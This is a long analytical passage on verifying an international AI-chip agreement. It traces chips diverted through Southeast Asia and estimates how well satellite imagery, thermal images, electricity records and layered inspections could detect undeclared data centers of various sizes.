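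Aivres began as the American arm of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US put on its Entity List in 2023. The business then changed its name but kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*. Aivres itself wasn't on the list. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm, but Inspur reportedly held only 33% of Aivres. Shipping records alone would have shown an American company selling to Southeast Asia. The reporters used thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites in three regions, and interviewed more than a dozen officials, executives and analysts.

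One of the largest projects that Aivres supplied was in Malaysia. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s there, in servers that Aolani Cloud would buy from Aivres. That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a smaller case, in which a Shanghai start-up rented chips in Jakarta and apparently broke no law.

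Renting chips abroad was generally legal through 2025, though the US interim rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for some rentals. The Wall Street Journal also reported that some Aivres servers went on from Southeast Asia to China, so the $5.6 billion can't be counted entirely as smuggling or entirely as lawful use. Adding it to Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would count some servers twice, since Aivres appears to have been one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

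A custodian needs separate totals for chips inside a country and chips its companies use abroad. If China handed over only its domestic chips, ByteDance could continue training models in Malaysia.

### When a state declares chips that nobody sold to it

China's known stock, from legal imports and its own factories, was about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. Suppose China declared 1.5 million. Inspectors who knew only about the legal chips would find 380,000 more than they expected and might think the declaration was generous. If smugglers had brought in 660,000, the declaration would be 280,000 short.

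An honest Chinese government might not know the total either. Some of the information is scattered among local officials and lenders. For example, a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency accepted a GB200 server as collateral in late 2025. Beijing could order banks, tax offices and data centers to report every restricted chip, which no foreign investigator can do. Some owners would still not report theirs, to protect their suppliers or avoid losing expensive hardware.

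Smuggled chips should also be missing from the country where they are recorded. If Nvidia has a chip on its books in Singapore but the chip is really in Shanghai, inspectors won't find it in Singapore. If companies in both countries had to declare their chips, inspectors could match serial numbers missing in Singapore with unexplained ones in China. They couldn't do this if the handover covered only China.

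A government that wanted to hide chips could close off much of the evidence that private smugglers leave behind:

| Evidence | When private smugglers hide chips | When a state hides chips |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customs and sales records | False labels and front companies conceal the buyer | Still available abroad, but the state could use military or diplomatic cargo |
| Company ownership | Registers and filings often reveal links | The state can seal its registers |
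| Procurement notices and loan filings | Buyers and lenders publish serial numbers or models | The state can classify them |
| Resale offers | Vendors need to advertise | The state can buy directly and ban advertising |
| Prosecutions | Police may be able to act at both ends of the route | Only foreign police will act |
| Trackers | Resellers search for them by hand | State laboratories can search every shipment |
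| Informants | Employees may talk for money | More people know, but they risk much harsher punishment |

Inspectors would find it easier to show that a country's declaration is incomplete than that a company is hiding a chip. They would only have to show that an undeclared chip entered the country and hasn't left, without connecting it to a particular company, which front companies make difficult. Hiding hundreds of thousands of chips would also involve many drivers, technicians and officials who could report it. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers who report export violations, modeled on an American financial regulator's scheme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. A custodian could offer similar rewards, and would probably need to offer asylum as well.

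The open records may not last, because Beijing could remove them as soon as negotiations begin. Chinese buyers published these notices and filings when nobody expected them to serve as evidence in a handover. Researchers have already copied many of them, and C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an earlier New York Times investigation. Governments that expect to negotiate a handover should start collecting such records now, along with the serial numbers of every chip that suppliers have sold into Southeast Asia.

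## Can satellite images, waste heat and electricity use reveal an undeclared data center?

Smuggled chips and chips a state makes itself may not appear in any record that inspectors can obtain, but they still need electricity. A running chip turns nearly all of that electricity into heat, which the owner has to remove before the chip overheats. A large undeclared cluster therefore needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. Much of this equipment is usually outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

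### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, because the server also contains ordinary processors, memory and fans. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than an average American home uses. For 100,000 chips:

100,000 × 1.275 kW ≈ 130 MW

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centers, adds 14% to this figure for other computing equipment. That brings the site's IT power, the most electricity that all its computing equipment can draw, to about 145 MW. Epoch AI normally assumes that cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies add another 20% at the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, which brings the total to between 175 and 205 MW.

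Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's site in Memphis has 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of IT power, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.45 kilowatts for an actual H100. A building with 145 MW of IT power could therefore hold 100,000 H100s or newer chips equivalent to about 170,000 H100s. Inspectors who know only the power can estimate a cluster's size, but not exactly how much computing it can do.

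### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI's researchers start with news reports, company announcements, social media posts, permits and other people's databases. These often give only a city or county, so the researchers search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there and matched its buildings to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

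The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free and frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 metres of ground. These are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs. To examine the equipment, Epoch AI buys images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. It looks for a combination of features that warehouses and factories rarely share:

- Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
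- Backup generators, usually in a row beside the building.
- A substation, where high-voltage lines from the grid connect to the site. In China, a building often covers the substation, but the cables are still visible.

Local permits can help estimate a data center's power demand. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower.

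Next, Epoch AI converts the cooling equipment into power. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. The last step converts power into chips:

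number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

For this step, Epoch AI has to know or guess the chip model. It usually infers the model from what the owner had recently bought, assuming chips go into service about three months after their sale.

### A worked site: Google's data center in Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document made it possible to check this, because it lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

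144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the conversion to IT power is less certain. Seven towers should be able to cool between 175 and 210 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which also draws on regulatory filings and on which chips were available, lists only 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips. An inspector who relied on the towers alone would have estimated more than twice as much IT power.

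The chips matter even more than the power. Epoch AI gives every building at the site the same IT power, but its estimates of their computing capacity differ tenfold:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
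| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The first three buildings add up to 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 170 to 330 MW. The same factor puts the computing capacity between about 140,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents, even if Epoch AI has guessed the chips correctly. The total also depends on whether Building 3 is running. In mid-May 2026 it looked almost complete, and Epoch AI assumed it would open by the end of June. If it didn't, the site had only 88,000 H100-equivalents.

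Several independent sources can narrow such a range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much bigger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

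### A site with Chinese chips

Satellite images are especially useful in China, where the state could control the records of both the chip maker and the buyer. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia that Huawei fills with its own Ascend chips. The campus has three zones, only two of which have enough cooling for AI.

Epoch AI looked for signs that the buildings were operating. A satellite typically records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. These streaks appeared above several cooling towers. On another date, water vapour was visible above some of the towers at one building but not at the building next door, where a crane was still standing. Two months later, that building had streaks too, and cars were parked in front.

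By August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and, assuming the chips are Huawei's, 81,000 H100-equivalents. Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents with the same power. Overhead images couldn't show whether Huawei had filled some of the racks with smuggled Blackwells, so an inspector would still have to go inside.

### How much of the world's stock has Epoch AI found?

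By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It includes 96 sites, most of them in the United States, with 15.1 GW of IT power. Their total capacity is 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Coverage has grown quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 15%, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026.

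Most of the other 54% is probably not secret. Epoch AI has concentrated on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it hasn't yet studied many sites below 100 MW. The 46% also doesn't measure how well the method would find a secret site, because Epoch AI generally learned about the sites in its database from companies, journalists and officials who weren't hiding them. A custodian could start by asking about any site in the database that wasn't declared.

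The custodian would also need its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch AI has published its method but doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers with satellite images but sells its results to companies.

Archived images may be the most valuable of all, because the declaring party can't change them. The first Omaha building opened more than two years after workers began clearing the land. If inspectors become suspicious of a site in 2028, they can check images from 2026 to see whether anyone was installing cooling towers. However, the archive may have long gaps. Epoch AI's record of Omaha covers almost five years but includes only five high-resolution images. The images also won't show land being cleared if a company puts its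 chips in an existing factory.

### What thermal images add

Ordinary photographs show what equipment a building has, but often not whether that equipment is running. A thermal camera can show which cooling units are hot by recording the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a site started operating. Drones get much closer than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace.

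SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, where computers run constantly to earn cryptocurrency. It shows heat from the mine's cooling systems and electrical equipment. This is good evidence that a satellite can detect heat from such a site, but the mine is one of the largest data centers in the United States. SatVu also knew where to look, and finding an unknown site would be harder.

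Each pixel in SatVu's image is 3.5 metres across and covers the same area as about 136 pixels in a 30-centimetre photograph. Analysts can see that one part of a roof is warmer than another, but they can't count the fans on it. They would normally combine a thermal image with a sharper photograph of the same building.

Clouds block thermal infrared just as they block visible light. On a clear day, a roof of 50,000 square metres can receive around 50 MW of sunlight, comparable to the heat from a sizeable cluster, so images taken at night are usually easier to interpret. Cooling towers get rid of much of their heat by evaporating water, so they may not look very hot. Analysts therefore can't convert temperature into megawatts without knowing how the cooling works.

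Finally, an image records only one moment. If the chips are idle when the satellite passes, the building may look like a warehouse. Inspectors need images from several nights, preferably at different hours, before concluding that nothing is running there.

### Searching whole countries with software

Epoch AI's researchers usually begin with a tip about where to look. To search an entire country, inspectors would need software that picks out likely data centers. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier for this purpose in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample, a size they equate with about 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

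A perfect score on large sites is encouraging, but its value depends on how many there were, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. If the sample contained 20, a classifier that finds only 86% of large data centers would still have a 5% chance of finding them all. With 200 sites, a classifier would have to find 98.5% of large data centers to have the same chance. They acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis, and they give no false-positive rate (the share of other buildings that the classifier mistakes for data centers).

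Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bench CLS*, assembled a much larger collection of 18,756 images and tested seven AI models on it. The images show airports, power plants, data centers and other infrastructure around the world at 10 metres a pixel. For data centers, they report an F1 score of 77.6%, which combines the share of real data centers a model finds with the share of its "data center" labels that are correct. Only airports and train stations scored higher. But every image was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, so the models never had to tell a data center from a warehouse or a shopping center, as inspectors would.

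The false-positive rate matters because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centers. The United States alone has nearly 6 million commercial buildings. Suppose inspectors search 5 million buildings, 20 of which are undeclared data centers. Their software finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others:

5,000,000 × 0.001 = 5,000 false alarms

19 / (19 + 5,000) ≈ 0.4%

Only about one in 264 flagged buildings is an undeclared data center, so a flag alone can justify a closer look but not an accusation. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on a sharper image of each building, checking all of them would take about 1,250 hours, or eight months of one person's work. If the analyst correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about 50 would remain alongside the 19 real sites, and inspectors could visit all of them. If the initial flagging had a false-positive rate of 1%, however, checking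 the images would take one analyst more than six years.

The closer look also has to use different evidence, or it may repeat the software's mistakes. A cooling tower, for example, proves little about a large building, since 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Backup generators and a large substation beside the tower would be stronger evidence. Baker and colleagues think satellite images would be especially useful combined with inspections of suspect sites. They are probably right, because even an excellent classifier would mostly flag buildings that aren't undeclared data centers.

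### What electricity records can show

Utilities record how much electricity each customer uses. An office uses most of its electricity during the day, while a data center tends to draw nearly the same amount day and night. Inspectors could ask utilities for a list of every customer with a large, flat load and cross off the sites they already know about. Wasil and colleagues also propose monitoring energy use to find unauthorised data centers.

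Many other customers have flat loads too, including aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from AI data centers because they are also buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, which identified 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW:

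10,275 MW / 137 = 75 MW per mine

At a large cloud company's site, 75 MW would run about 43,000 H100s. All the mines together could power nearly 6 million. An inspector who treated every large, flat load as a hidden AI cluster would suspect more than a hundred mines in one country, as well as ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which the people who made it think is probably too low.

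Other evidence can help distinguish cryptocurrency mines from data centers. Miners can tolerate power cuts better than most data center operators, so their sites often lack rows of backup generators. The mining company may also be able to show invoices for mining machines, which can't train AI models. But a site identified as a mine may later be used for AI. Some mining companies have already moved into AI, and their power supply stays the same when they replace the machines.

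Inspectors can't find an undeclared data center by comparing the electricity a whole grid generates with the electricity its customers use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would add less than 0.05% to the average load in the United States, while American grids lose about 5% of their electricity on the way to customers. The records of individual customers are far more useful, but inspectors would depend on the utility to provide them honestly. State-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, so a government that wanted to hide a cluster could alter its electricity records as easily as it could alter Huawei's sales records.

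A site that generates its own power may hardly appear in a utility's records. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. An inspector who checked only the Memphis utility's records would probably have missed them. But turbines are visible from above, and in the United States they need an air quality permit. They also need fuel, so inspectors could ask the pipeline company about its customers.

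Water bills may provide another clue. Cooling towers that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would use roughly 3,500 tonnes of water a day. Few warehouses need that much, but a food factory or a power station might.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual load. The combination works best if innocent sites that resemble a data center in one source usually don't in the other. A smelter would be easy to rule out because it has a flat load but looks nothing like a data center, while a cryptocurrency mine might resemble one in both sources.

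### Balancing the energy at a declared site

Electricity is more informative at a declared site, where inspectors know which chips should be present and can install their own meter. Suppose a company declares 50,000 H100s in one data center. Using Epoch AI's assumptions for a large cloud company, the most the site should draw is:

50,000 × 1.45 kW × 1.2 ≈ 87 MW

If the meter averages 105 MW over a week, the declared chips can't account for at least 18 MW:

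18 MW / (1.45 kW × 1.2) ≈ 10,300 chips

The site may therefore contain another 10,000 H100s or more. It may also contain equipment that isn't on a list of AI chips, such as ordinary servers, or its cooling may be less efficient than the inspectors assumed. They should measure the cooling and inspect every large cable that leaves the switchroom before drawing a conclusion.

A reading below 87 MW is much weaker evidence that the site has no extra chips. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If all the chips ran at 70%, the company could operate about 71,000 H100s within the 87 MW limit, 21,000 of them undeclared.

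Inspectors can close much of this gap by also putting meters on the declared racks and the cooling equipment. Suppose the whole site averages 80 MW. The declared racks and their network equipment use 50 MW, and the cooling and everything else that inspectors can identify use 16 MW:

80 − 50 − 16 = 14 MW

The missing 14 MW would run about 9,700 H100s at full power, or nearly 14,000 at 70%. As in a plutonium plant, the smallest loss inspectors can detect depends on the size of the site. A 1% error in the main meter would be 0.8 MW, enough to run about 550 H100s at full power.

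Old electricity bills can show that chips were removed before an inspection. If the site averaged 130 MW until a month before the inspection and 87 MW since then, the owner has switched off or removed equipment equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. The owner may have finished a training run, so inspectors should ask to see the idle chips.

An energy balance can't detect chips that are switched off, so a company could keep 5,000 H100s in boxes in the basement without changing the result. It could also power a secret room through a separate cable that bypasses the inspectors' meter. Inspectors therefore need both a physical count and an energy balance. Searching the storerooms can turn up boxed chips, and the meters may reveal running chips in a room that the inspectors never found.

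### Recognising AI training from the meter

Fast power readings can also give clues about what the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that answer users' requests don't share a cycle like this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of those runs within a day. In small tests, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good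 model.

The program needs at least two power readings a second, but electricity companies often record a customer's use only every 15 minutes or every hour. A custodian would therefore have to install its own meter at a site it already knew about, so the method can't find hidden data centers. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated all their power data, and results from a real data center may be worse. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal entirely.

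The program detects any regular cycle in the right range, whether or not training causes it, and it doesn't count the chips. It would be most useful if, as in the Scher draft, owners kept running their chips. It might also help test an owner's claim that a suspicious building is only a cryptocurrency mine. Kimpson and colleagues compared chips used for training with chips answering users' requests, so someone would first have to check that the program doesn't also flag mining machines.

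## What size of undeclared cluster can these checks find?

Satellite images and electricity records work best on large sites, so a custodian needs to know how small an undeclared cluster can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that inspectors could find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody had tried to hide them, but couldn't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000. These sizes are well above the 1,000 H100s that might serve as a significant quantity.

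Koopmanschap and Barten compare the search for undeclared clusters with two other tasks: keeping new chips under control and preventing misuse at monitored sites. They expect the search to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. Inspectors can monitor known chips in a cluster of any size, but they can find unknown chips only through the traces they leave, and small clusters leave few. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, though, inspectors only have to search once, at the start.

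### Four sizes compared

Koopmanschap and Barten assume a rounded figure of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. An actual H100 server needs nearly 30% more per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | The largest data centers and factories |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled plant | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
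| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus many hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 data centers, plus millions of other buildings |

The biggest drop in detectability is between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, because the cooling towers used at large sites make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a building that size would rarely need so much cooling for any other purpose. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but that is still around 175,000 buildings, so analysts also have to judge the size of the equipment. They would look for tall towers on the ground, not the small rooftop units that some ordinary buildings have.

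Standard designs for a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that are also common on mid-size office buildings. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of US commercial buildings, about 2.5 million. Sharper pictures from drones or aircraft would show the same ordinary equipment.

Electricity records also become less useful as clusters get smaller. A constant load of 10 MW at least stands out, but a constant 100 kW could be a cold store or a telephone exchange. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less publicity. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions, but only near the building, so inspectors can use them to help confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country.

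### How firm is the 10,000 figure?

The figure rests mainly on the test of Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every larger site but missed all four below 10 MW. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, or roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Four misses are also weak evidence that it can't find small sites. A classifier that found 53% of them would still miss four out of four about 5% of the time:

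(1 − 0.53)^4 ≈ 0.05

Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may already do better.

The figure could also be too optimistic, because Clymer had to test the classifier on data centers that people already knew about. Epoch AI's researchers, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, expect to miss some sites that are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. They also say that many data centers below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at a tenth of that power.

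Whether a detection limit of 10,000 is good enough depends on the rule inspectors must enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals, some of which limit a cluster's speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second (about 100 H100s) and ban clusters above 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets both limits ten times higher.

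If nobody hid anything, inspectors could probably find most clusters that broke either ban. They would be much less likely to find unlicensed clusters just above the lower limits, or an undeclared set of chips just above the Scher draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

The limits on training runs differ even more. The Scher draft bans runs of 10^24 operations, while the other two proposals set the limit at 10^27. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, which inspectors might just miss, could reach the Scher limit in about three days at 40% of peak speed. It would need about eight years to reach 10^27, so it would be nearly useless for breaking the looser limit.

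Governments may have to settle for a rule they can check. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes each side's number as a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspections. A chip agreement could similarly leave out small clusters, but this would be a poor compromise if they were dangerous.

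### When the owner is hiding the cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten say the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain. They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't calculate the chance of finding a hidden cluster of any size, so their range of 10,000 to 100,000 is best understood as a judgement. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance.

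Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They start from the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI doesn't assign to named companies outside China. They think investigators could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

The final million depends on a guess about how much investigators could trace. If they could trace only half of the 4.5 million, about 2.25 million would remain. The data are also about a year old.

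Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents all count as traced, but if Google left 2% of them off its declaration, 100,000 would be missing.

Even if the figure of a million chips were right, it would limit only the total number of hidden chips. A single cluster of that size would be nearly as big as Colossus 2 in Memphis, so satellites would very probably reveal it. The same chips could be split into a hundred clusters of 10,000, each much harder to find.

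Inspectors can get a firmer limit from the chips they have counted themselves. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that it is hard to prove that no hidden site exists. But the supply of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer that could be hidden. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 99% of them. The other 200,000 would be enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. To rule out even one such cluster, they would have to account for more than 99.95%:

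1 − 10,000 / 20,000,000 = 99.95%

Harack and colleagues add that secret chip production would make the total itself wrong.

### How independent checks combine

No single check has to find every cluster, because another may find what it misses. Suppose analysts have a 50% chance of finding a particular hidden cluster in satellite images, a 40% chance of finding it in electricity records and a 30% chance of finding it in sales records. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

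0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%

Together they would find 79% of such clusters, compared with 50% for the best check alone. Harack and colleagues give an example with two stronger checks. A party with a 20% chance of evading one and a 5% chance of evading the other has a 1% chance of evading both.

This multiplication is valid only if the failure of one check doesn't make another more likely to fail. If the sales records lead inspectors only to clusters that they would also have found in the electricity records, the third check adds nothing and inspectors miss 30%. If the satellite images also reveal every cluster that the other two checks would find, inspectors miss 50%.

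A shared weakness can matter even if it is rare. In Harack and colleagues' example, suppose that something defeats both checks at once in 3% of cases, and that the chance of evasion is still 1% in the rest:

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 4%

The party's chance of escaping detection has roughly quadrupled. Checks can also work better together than independent checks would, if each is good at finding what the others miss.

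The most important weakness the physical checks share is probably that nearly all of them work less well on small clusters. If the three detection chances fell to 10%, 10% and 15% for a cluster of 1,000 chips, inspectors would miss it 69% of the time. Results for large clusters are therefore a poor guide to how well the checks find small ones.

Spreading 10,000 chips over ten such sites wouldn't necessarily keep them hidden, though. If each site has an independent 69% chance of escaping detection, all ten would escape only about 2% of the time. Inspectors would find about three of the ten on average, and the records there might lead them to others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument about a secret network of tens of thousands of small sites, where technicians would have to visit every site and any technician might report the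 network. The 2% estimate again depends on independence, and whatever hides one of the ten sites may hide them all.

Inspectors also have to decide how many checks must flag a building before they visit it. Suppose each of the original three checks wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings. In a country with 5 million buildings, at least one check would flag about 150,000 of them, far too many to visit. Only about 1,500 would get two or more flags, but if inspectors visited only those, they would find 35% of the hidden clusters instead of the 79% they would find by visiting every flagged building. Inspectors could do better by first examining buildings with one flag more closely in images or records, then visiting those that still look suspicious.

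### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. They intend each layer to cover the whole problem, from checking declared work to dealing with hidden clusters, so that if one fails, the others provide backup.

| Layer | How it checks declared chips | How it deals with hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips produce signed records of their work | Chips refuse to run work that breaks the rules |
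| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Tamper-proof servers refuse such work |
| Physical sensors | Analysts compare power use and other readings with the declared work | Inspectors trace samples of chips from factory to destruction |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report false declarations | Staff report hidden sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Inspectors do the same for hidden sites |
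| National intelligence | Agencies look for evidence of false declarations | Agencies look for hidden sites |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to the six, because a determined state could get around them. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on satellite images more than on anything else, but the two views are compatible because their more optimistic result assumes that nobody is hiding anything.

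The first three layers would be of limited use in the initial search because chips already in use generally don't block forbidden work, and many have no complete record of who has held them. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could reconstruct the history of many of these chips. They estimate that replacing existing chips with more secure ones would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

A cluster containing only old chips could therefore escape the first three layers at once. If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of revealing a hidden cluster, together they would miss it 12% of the time. If the first three didn't apply, the other three would miss it 34% of the time.

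Informants and interviews need the least preparation, but Harack and colleagues doubt these methods would work on militaries or secret government projects. In those cases, a custodian would depend heavily on national intelligence agencies, as the IAEA has. Other countries can't easily check what an agency tells them. Baker and colleagues suggest that in an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could rely on each rival's strong interest in catching the other cheating.

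Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They estimate a crash programme could make a few important data centers verifiable in about a year, and wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. But these estimates are mainly for checking computations at known sites. For hidden sites, they rely on satellites and intelligence to limit how much a state can leave off its declaration.

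They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers can train a model across many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency. If that is possible, inspectors can't ignore clusters of 1,000 chips just because each is too small to be dangerous alone.

### How the limit moves over time

Clymer's test measured sites by their power, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year. If a 10 MW site can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents today, one filled with the newest chips could hold 16,000 after a year and about 41,000 after three:

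10,000 × 1.6^3 ≈ 41,000

Epoch AI's estimates for Google's Omaha site imply a similar rate. The site now has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI expects that to grow 2.7 times in roughly two years, to about 2,290 per megawatt by the third quarter of 2028 (904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW).

This trend helps someone hide a cluster only if they can still get new chips. If the custodian controls new production, a cluster hidden at the start has to keep using its old chips, which need as much power as before.

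Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they make old chips more useful. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10,000 chips because that many could train a dangerous model in a given time. A year later, the same job would need only:

10,000 / 6 ≈ 1,667 chips

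Those chips would draw about 1.7 MW, and Clymer's classifier missed every site of 3.2 MW or less. After two years, 278 chips would be enough. An agreement could therefore begin with a threshold that satellite monitoring is barely good enough to enforce, and within a year it could no longer be good enough.

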